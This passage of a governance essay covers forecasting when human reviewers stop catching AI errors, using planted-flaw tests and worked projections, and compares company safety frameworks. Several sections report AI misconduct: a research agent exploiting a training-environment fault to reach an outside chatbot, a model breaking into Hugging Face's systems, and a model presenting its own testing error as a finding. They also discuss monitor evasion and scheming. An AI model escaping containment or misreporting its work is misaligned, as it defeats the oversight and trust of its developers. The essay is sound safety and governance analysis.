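A 100-point improvement in the overseer would offset more than 100 points of improvement in the model in Mafia and Wargames, where Guards had the steeper line, but less than 100 in Backdoor Code. But a developer shouldn't assume that a tool raises $\delta$. AI assistance helped people in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, but made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes in the one by Shi and colleagues. The developer should move the failure point only after testing the tool on errors it already knows about and finding that reviewers catch more of them.

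### A worked projection

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors planted in one model's work and 80% of those planted in the work of a model that scores 14 index points higher. The developer has decided to stop relying on the reviewers if detection falls to 60%, and wants to estimate when that will happen.

A straight line through the two percentages would reach 60% after another 28 points. But that line would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. The usual alternative is to extend the logarithm of the odds. At 90%, reviewers catch nine errors for each one they miss, at 80% they catch four, and at 60% they catch one and a half. The number of index points from 80% to 60% is then

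$$14 \times \frac{\ln 4 - \ln 1.5}{\ln 9 - \ln 4} \approx 14 \times \frac{0.981}{0.811} \approx 17.$$

The Elo formula gives some reason to prefer this line, because it makes the log-odds of success proportional to the difference in ratings. If the model's rating rises steadily and the reviewers' rating stays the same, the log-odds fall steadily.

Two measurements are a thin basis for a forecast. If the decline is 1.5 times as steep as estimated, detection falls to 60% after about 11 points. At 14 points a year, that takes just under 10 months, compared with a little over 14 months on the central estimate.

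The figure of 1.5 has a statistical basis if each test used about 400 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the decline would then run from about half to 1.5 times the measured slope, so the failure point could be 11 to 34 points away, or roughly 10 to 29 months. This treats the latest figure of 80% as exact. Allowing for error in that figure too shortens the cautious estimate from 11 points to about 9. With only 100 planted errors in each test, the results would be just about consistent with no decline.

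The developer should act once its models score 11 points above the latest one tested instead of waiting for 17, which leaves a safety margin of about 6 points. On the central line, detection would then be about 68%. The plan can use that rate as a second trigger, so that the developer acts as soon as either the index score reaches the 11-point mark or measured detection falls to about 68%.

### Sudden jumps and uneven skills

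A margin is useful only if a developer's next model doesn't pass all of it at once. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later. That was five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from September, gave a central estimate of about 168 for that week and a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the record was at the top of the interval.

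Part of the apparent surprise may come from revisions to the scale. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores over time, and GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee compared it with Fable 5.1, three points lower than its later score. A developer should score old and new models on the same version of the index before measuring a jump. Otherwise, it could mistake a revision for progress.

In the worked example, a five-point jump would use up most of the six-point margin. Adding the jump to the margin gives 11 points, so the developer should act when its models are only about 6 points above the latest one tested and detection is still around 74%. Some developers need more room because the steps between their own models are larger than five points. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison, so Anthropic's step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was about 10 points, or 7 if Fable 5.1's score later rose by as much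 as Astra's. A developer can divide a large step into smaller ones by testing its reviewers on partly trained versions of the next model.

The trend can also change. Before models that reason at length arrived, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Anyone who extended that line in September 2024 would have expected a best score of about 144 by June 2026. The actual score was 162, so the projection would have been about 18 points too low, which is more than the distance to the failure point in the worked example.

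This is a strong argument against relying on a projected date, but a much weaker one against a failure point expressed in units of capability, because a gap of 17 index points is the same size whether it takes 14 months or 5 to close. The date is still useful for deciding how soon to hire reviewers or build tools, but the commitment to act should depend on the measured capability.

Uneven skills are harder to account for in a projection. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation's work and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output too low for the models it was testing,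 so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

Astra had just set a record score in mathematics, but a person still noticed the mistake, so reviewers could still check at least some of this work. Fable 5.2 also fell short in Hong's later test, despite its higher index score. A developer therefore needs a separate projection for each kind of task, and some of the projected dates may be years apart.

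The kinds of error also change. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though it falls well behind in some areas. Mollick adds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. If so, they will also be harder to plant in a test, and a test that reuses older models' errors will be a poorer guide to newer models.

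### When the known answers run out

A projection depends on testing whether evaluators catch errors that somebody can confirm, and such errors become scarce near the failure point. To plant an error, a developer has to know that the original work was sound, and on the hardest tasks there may be nobody who can tell. The last reliable measurements then come from easier tasks, and the developer cannot directly check the projection for the hardest ones.

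The developer could test the method on reviewers who will fail sooner, such as junior reviewers or experienced ones given a quarter of the usual time, using tasks that its best experts can still mark. These reviewers should reach their failure point while trusted answers still exist. The developer can then fit a line to their results on the easier tasks and check how well it predicts their results on the harder ones. If the line predicts failure after 17 points but the reviewers fail after 12, the true decline was about 1.4 times as steep as the forecast. Several such trials would be a better basis for the safety margin than the statistical error in two measurements.

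But reviewers with little time may fail differently from experts facing ideas that no person understands. The reviewers might gradually miss more errors, while the experts might be unable to follow any of the work once it depends on an unfamiliar concept. The trials test a developer's forecasts on problems of ordinary difficulty, so a good record there is only modest evidence that the forecasts will be right in the harder case.

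Tests can go further in mathematics, because computers can now verify proofs that people can't follow. A developer could take an explanation of a verified proof, plant errors in it and ask mathematicians to find them. It could keep making the proofs harder without relying on a person to know the right answer. Before planting the errors, someone would still have to check that the explanation matched the verified proof. Nothing similar exists for safety assessments, so their projections should have the widest ranges.

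### The objection that nobody can specify thresholds in advance

Anthropic has tried for longer than most companies to decide in advance what it will do as its models improve. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out what it called if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability. The company defined the first levels in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined, because it found the right safeguards hard to specify for models several generations away.

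When it published the third version of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Biological weapons were the main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

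The same delay would affect tests of human reviewers. If a trial takes six months and frontier models gain 7 index points in that time, a measured detection rate of 80% is out of date when the developer receives it. Based on the line from the worked example, reviewers would by then catch only about 73% of errors in the newest models' work.

In other respects, reviewer reliability should be easier to measure than biological risk. Anthropic was trying to infer what a malicious person could do with a model's help. A developer that tests its reviewers can directly observe how many errors they miss, and can mix the test into their ordinary work. Anthropic's difficulties are therefore a poor reason not to name a failure point for code and other crisp tasks, though they are a reason to design the tests carefully. Fuzzy tasks are more like Anthropic's case, because experts may disagree about whether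 a planted flaw matters at all. A developer could then be as unsure as Anthropic was about whether it had passed the threshold.

A plan can allow for this uncertainty by giving a range. In the worked example, it would put the failure point between 11 and 34 index points away. But a developer can then wait until the far end of the range before doing anything. The commitment to act should therefore apply from the near end, and the developer should have to produce new test results if it wants to wait longer. When Anthropic was unsure about its own thresholds, it similarly applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had passed those thresholds.

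Early warning levels allow for the time it takes to gather good evidence. The developer could start a large trial when a cheap, regular test shows that detection has fallen to 74%, so that the result arrives before detection reaches 60%, the expected failure point. If the trial is unfinished when the models reach the near end of the projected range, the developer would act without its result.

The remaining reply is to revise the forecast on a schedule. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At 14 points a year, the best models gain about 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. The early warning level in the worked example is 6 points away, so if a developer tested its reviewers every six months, models could pass that level between tests. Testing every three months would probably give the developer one result before models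 reached it. A test before each major release would also guard against sudden gains.

Scheduled revision also gives a developer regular opportunities to postpone its failure point. A delay is sometimes justified, for example when a new tool has measurably improved detection. The developer should publish each old forecast beside the result that followed it, so that outsiders can judge whether a delay is justified. If detection keeps falling faster than forecast, the next forecast should use a steeper line and a wider margin.

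## What the statement should contain, and how far published plans go

A forecast of when reviewers will fail changes nothing unless the safety plan specifies what must be done in response and who must do it. The plan also has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it. Nine entries for each kind of task would meet these requirements. No published plan contains all nine, so the list below draws on what research suggests about testing reviewers and forecasting when they will fail. The company in the example is invented, and its numbers come from the worked projection above.

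| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task class | Changes to the company's internal software tools that would take a skilled engineer 8 to 40 hours |
| Evaluators and their resources | Staff engineers with at least five years' experience, four hours per change, free to run the code, helped by one named AI reviewer |
| Criterion | Reviewers miss at most 40% of serious planted flaws and approve at least 90% of sound changes. The limit applies only while at least 90% of changes are sound before review |
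| Current measurement | Reviewers caught 320 of 400 planted flaws in the work of the newest model, which scores 160 on a software index, and 360 of 400 for a model that scores 146 |
| Projected range | Reviewers will reach the limit at a score between 171 and 194, most likely 177 |
| Margin | The first action comes at 166, which leaves room for a five-point jump before the near end of the range |
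| Action | At 166, or if reviewers catch less than 74% of flaws, start a large trial and give the model no longer tasks. At 171, or below 68%, stop training on approvals, stop counting them as evidence of safety, and limit the model to changes under 8 hours |
| Who decides | The head of safety orders the action. The chief executive can delay it only by publishing the reasons |
| Date of revision | A new test every three months and before each major release. The next forecast is due on 1 March 2027, and the company will publish it beside this one |

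A limit of 40% looks lax, so the developer should explain it. Here the company needs 95% of approved changes to be sound, and about 90% are sound before anyone reviews them. The earlier formula for the highest tolerable false acceptance rate gives 43%, which the company rounds down. If only 80% of changes were sound before review, the formula would give 19%, and reviewers who miss 20% of unsound changes would already exceed the limit. The criterion therefore has a condition attached, which the company can check by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of changes.

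The same reasoning gives a much stricter limit where mistakes are more serious. If 99.9% of approved outputs had to be sound, reviewers could miss only 0.8% of flaws. To show that with 95% confidence, they would have to catch about 370 planted flaws in a row.

The statement should also cover tests that never happen, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a bad result would be to postpone the test. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines offer a useful precedent. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a training job must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. A developer could treat an overdue reviewer test the same way and take the action it had planned for a failed test.

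### Choosing the action

The right action depends on what the developer uses approval for. If ratings are used in training, the developer should stop training on them first, because each further round rewards the flaws that reviewers overlook. It must also stop training with reward models built from earlier ratings and AI graders tuned to agree with the reviewers, since both would pass on the same mistakes. The model may then stop improving at the task. Stopping also doesn't fix flaws the model has already learned or make reviewers better at deciding whether to release it.

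A developer could instead switch to another evaluation method, such as formal proofs, debate between AI systems or ratings given after the results are known, depending on the task. But it should name a replacement only if it has already tried the method on similar work and measured how many flaws get through. If it only promises to research a better method, staff may have nothing to switch to when reviewers reach their limit.

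Restricting use is easier to reverse. The developer keeps the model on tasks that reviewers can still judge, and lifts the restriction if better tools bring the miss rate down. The restriction has to cover the company's own staff as well as its customers, or the company's own agents could go on writing code that nobody can properly review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that models in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and that OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a large change in risk.

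A pause is the most disruptive of these options, but it has happened. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research agent exploited a fault in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company halted the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two layers of blocking. A person still has to decide to stop a research model, but OpenAI can now cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

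That pause followed an event that anyone could recognise as a problem. There is no such event when reviewers start to miss more flaws, so a pause for this reason has to depend on test results. It also needs a condition for ending, such as a replacement method that keeps missed flaws within the old limit when tested on newly planted ones. Without such a condition, the company is likely to resume when the delay becomes too costly, whether or not anything has improved.

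For internal tools, ending training on approvals and restricting use will usually be enough. A pause makes more sense when the developer can no longer judge whether its next model is safe and has no tested replacement for that judgement.

### Handing the judgement to AI

The remaining option is to let AI systems make the judgements that people no longer can. Ryan Greenblatt makes a qualified case for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Greenblatt defines full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks the systems given this role should be only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy.

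The argument for staying near the minimum is that extra capability adds danger faster than usefulness. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, and easier to contain if they do. People can also oversee them more easily on a given task, so training is more likely to make them really try to do what people want. The first systems don't need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because they might run more than 30 times as fast.

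They wouldn't have to be perfect either. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of AI makes the next one better aligned and wiser. Staying in the basin takes extra work, which Greenblatt measures as a tax on progress. If an advance in capability takes $T$ months of work and the tax is $\tau$, doing both with the same resources takes

$$T(1+\tau)$$

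months. With $T = 6$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the developer needs 9 months, and so a lead of 3 months over a rival that skips the safety work. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or could exceed ten times the capability work, which would turn 6 months into 66. The AI systems might also gain time, for example by helping to negotiate a slowdown.

Greenblatt tentatively estimates that a well-prepared handover would have a better than 90% chance of managing these risks with about a month's lead. But Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming and made sure that tests of the AI's behaviour are not misleading, and considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. Greenblatt warns that a rushed handover carries huge risks, that a bad one could lead directly to catastrophe, and that more time for safety work would be much better. The basin might be hard to reach or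 might not exist. Nobody knows exactly which skills the systems need, and both people and the systems themselves may be unable to tell whether the systems are good enough.

This last risk matters most for an advance statement, because people have to decide whether to trust the system that takes over while they can still judge it. So there are two levels to forecast: $M$, the minimum capability at which deference could work, and $F$, the failure point for human evaluation of the candidate. A developer can defer with good evidence only if $M$ is below $F$. If its forecasts for the two are independent and roughly normal,

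$$P(M < F) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_F - \mu_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_M^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each forecast and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a developer puts $M$ at an index score of 190 with a standard deviation of 6, and $F$ at 195 with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that a suitable range exists is then about 69%. In the other 31% of cases, a system capable enough to take over is already beyond what people can assess.

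A plan that lists deference as its action should therefore give both forecasts, along with a fallback in case the range does not exist. Greenblatt also describes partial deference, in which people hand some tasks to AI, such as technical safety work, and keep others, such as strategic choices. This suits a statement with a separate entry for each kind of task, because reviewers will reach their limits on different tasks at different times.

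### The nearest legal duty

European law already requires something close to parts of an advance statement. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks (those large enough to affect society as a whole). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

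Measure 7.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to explain to regulators why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". The explanation has to include their safety margins, which should allow for uncertainties such as capability gains after the assessment and weaknesses in the tests.

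The Code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their current model has not reached. They must then forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions.

The Code already covers ranges, margins and conditions that would undermine a safety argument, but it doesn't require any of them to concern human evaluators. The tiers describe the model, and a signatory doesn't have to report how many flaws its reviewers miss or the level at which they will miss too many. The signatory could satisfy Measure 7.2 by naming a different condition, such as the discovery of a new way around its safeguards. Signatories send the full report to regulators and have to publish only a summary,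 and only when that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

A developer could nevertheless include an advance statement in this report without any change to the Code. The invented company might write, "Our justification relies on engineers reviewing our agents' code. It would no longer hold if they missed more than 40% of serious planted flaws." Measure 7.2 arguably already requires such a sentence wherever a safety argument rests on human approval. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that human supervision would become unreliable, so it could hardly call that condition unforeseeable. This reading is plausible, but the text doesn't settle whether it is correct.

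### What the companies have published

Three leading developers have published detailed plans. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its duties under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's current safeguards. Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, and a longer research paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

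| Plan | What sets off a response | Point at which people can no longer judge outputs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy and roadmap | Capability thresholds, plus regular reports on the risks of all its released models | None, though the company reports that one threshold is getting harder to rule out | The company, with a trust that can request outside review |
| OpenAI, Preparedness and Frontier Governance Frameworks | High and Critical capability thresholds | None, though the second framework covers models that get around oversight | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
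| OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk* | Each move from research to staff use to release, and alarms from monitors | None, though OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor a model | Safety reviews, with the same internal group and board committee |
| Google DeepMind, framework version 3.1 | Tracked and critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds for the critical ones | None, though the previous version had one for monitoring | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
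| Google DeepMind, technical approach | No triggers, because it is a research programme | Expects people to need AI help in judging advanced systems, but gives no level | Not specified |

The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, came closest of these plans to stating a failure point. It defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The suggested response was to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. At Level 2, monitoring the model's outputs is no longer enough, because the company can't detect or rule out that risk even while doing so.

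It still fell well short of an advance statement. Google DeepMind labelled the whole section illustrative, attached no measurement to either level, and listed the response to Level 2 as future work. Level 2 also concerned whether a monitor could notice a model working against people, but reviewers can fail to judge research even when the model that wrote it is not trying to work against them.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, drops Level 2, so the framework no longer names a level at which monitoring fails. The definition of Level 1 survives almost word for word as a "tracked capability level", with a stronger requirement than before. Once a model reaches it, the company must now periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal use. The framework's list of changes includes the merging of the misalignment section into another section, but not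 the removal of Level 2. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter about AI risk, this was the first version published without a press release.

OpenAI has moved towards naming a limit on monitoring. On 30 November 2026, it proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. It suggests deciding when a model needs the check partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but perplexity doesn't describe the people monitoring the model. The company also gave neither the first cutoff nor the evidence that would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build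 more capable AI* (2026).

According to 日本時事新聞, one of OpenAI's reasons for strict containment during research is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. In effect, the company already assumes that human review doesn't cover this work and relies on isolation and automatic monitors. It adopted this position after its models had broken out of containment, not because they had reached a stated level of capability.

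Anthropic has come closest to acting on a weakening of its own judgement. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The decision depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. It published the first report under this commitment in February 2026, for Opus 4.6. But it had not measured how unreliable the assessments had become or set a point at which it would stop using them.

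### What critics object to, and what the companies reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has independent experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, none of the seven companies scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. One reviewer wrote that no company had a coherent plan that anyone could act on. Most of the plans in the table are newer than this edition, but the reviewer's complaint still applies to human evaluation, because none of the plans sets out what the company will do when its reviewers can no longer judge the work.

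*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and to halt development if they can't. Developers use these tests to argue that a model is safe, but every test rests on assumptions, for example that its easier tasks are a fair stand-in for the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers currently can't justify many of these assumptions.

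"Our reviewers can tell whether this output is correct" is an assumption of the same kind, so an advance statement would partly meet MIRI's demand. But MIRI's proposal stops development unless the developer can defend the assumption, while an advance statement lets the developer carry on until the measurements approach a limit. MIRI's rule is safer where a mistake would be catastrophic, but it would stop much ordinary work if regulators applied it to every use of human judgement.

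The companies give several reasons for leaving their plans open. Google DeepMind writes that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the relevant level. It also says that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them, and that the assessments still involve subjective analysis. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, because AI systems develop new kinds of complexity as they become more capable.

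These reasons apply most strongly to choosing safeguards for models that don't exist yet, but they don't explain why none of these plans reports how many planted flaws the company's reviewers miss today.

### Who sets the limit and who can move it

In all these plans, the company that profits from a model also sets the limits on it. The newsletter's review of version 3.1 calls Google DeepMind's new governance section thin and objects to its reliance on internal judgement. The section is one short paragraph that mentions clearly defined responsibilities but doesn't list the positions that hold them. OpenAI's framework is more explicit. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can at least tell from this who would be responsible for overruling a warning.

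OpenAI's training guidelines include more safeguards against a bad decision. As 卜 describes them, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. A rule like this would suit an advance statement because one worried leader could stop the work. It helps less if all the leaders rely on the same reviewers' approvals and make the same mistake.

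Companies can also change a limit as a model approaches it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

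None of these changes proves bad faith. OpenAI was also adding monitoring, which used about 20% extra computing, so it was not only loosening its rules. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so that is a sensible time to improve the rule, but it is also when they gain most from loosening it. A developer could address this by applying the stricter of the old and new limits to any model it has already trained, and the new limit alone to later models.

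Nobody can show that a company broke a vague plan. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. If the policy had only required testing "regularly", there would have been no missed deadline to disclose. Precise commitments make a company easier to criticise than a competitor that promised less, and the competitor faces no comparable disadvantage for its vagueness unless regulators or customers start to demand numbers.

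Competition also affects what a company will do when human evaluation stops working. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. This pressure is a good reason not to expect one company to pause for long, but a company could still publish a failure point, because testing reviewers costs little compared with a training run and gives competitors no obvious advantage.

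Google DeepMind's framework shows how competition can gradually weaken safeguards. For misuse risks, the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, because a criminal could use one of those instead. If every company reasons this way, the weakest protection on the market affects what all of them consider acceptable. The argument may be sound for misuse, but it doesn't apply to human evaluation, because a competitor's unreliable reviewers don't make a developer's own reviewers more reliable. Google DeepMind doesn't list this comparison among its considerations for judging safeguards against misalignment, and an advance statement should leave it out too.

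### The case for outside review

Outside reviewers could reduce the developer's control over the result. Ideally, they would choose the planted flaws and keep them secret, so that the developer couldn't prepare its staff for a particular test. They would also see the raw results before the developer did, and confirm that it took the promised action. The developer should also need their approval to move the failure point to a higher level of capability.

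Companies have accepted parts of this. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It also approves the reviewers, so managers can't pick them alone. OpenAI uses outside testers before it releases its most capable models. After one of its research models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the incident. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

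Outside reviewers need access to unreleased models and confidential work, and auditors who depend on a company for future contracts may hesitate to fail it. A more basic problem is that independence makes reviewers less biased but not more capable. If a piece of AI research is beyond the company's best experts, it will probably be beyond the auditor's as well. Outsiders can still check things that don't require understanding the research, such as whether the company ran the test on time, how many planted flaws its experts missed, and whether it then did what it had promised.

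### The risk of false precision

A written limit can also make people overconfident. In the invented example, an executive may remember only the most likely failure point, 177, and forget that the range around it covers about 20 months of progress.

For example, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would detect the risk before a model grew past a dangerous level. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because it couldn't make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. A reader of the original policy could reasonably have believed that the buffer had a firmer basis. But the company had to explain the shortfall only because it had published a specific number, whereas a promise to keep "an adequate margin" would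 have hidden the same uncertainty.

Numbers can also distort behaviour. Staff may train for the test if the company judges them by their miss rate, and managers may treat a result just inside the limit as permission to carry on as before. A developer can reduce both problems by taking the action whenever reviewers fail the test, but not treating a pass as proof that the model is safe. It should also report the interval and the raw counts alongside the estimate.

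Even a wide numerical range may be too precise for fuzzy tasks, because experts disagree about which outputs are flawed. The developer could instead use a trigger that people can observe without settling which experts are right. For example, it might stop relying on expert approval if two separate panels reach opposite conclusions on more than one in five safety assessments. The developer should state that the one-in-five threshold is a choice about acceptable risk.

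For some judgements the developer will have no measurement, and it should write that in the entry instead of guessing. This is probably true today of overall safety assessments, since no company in the table has published a miss rate for them. Until it has a result, the developer has no measured basis for treating its experts' approval as strong evidence that a model is safe, so its plan should rely on restrictions and containment that would still work if the experts were wrong.
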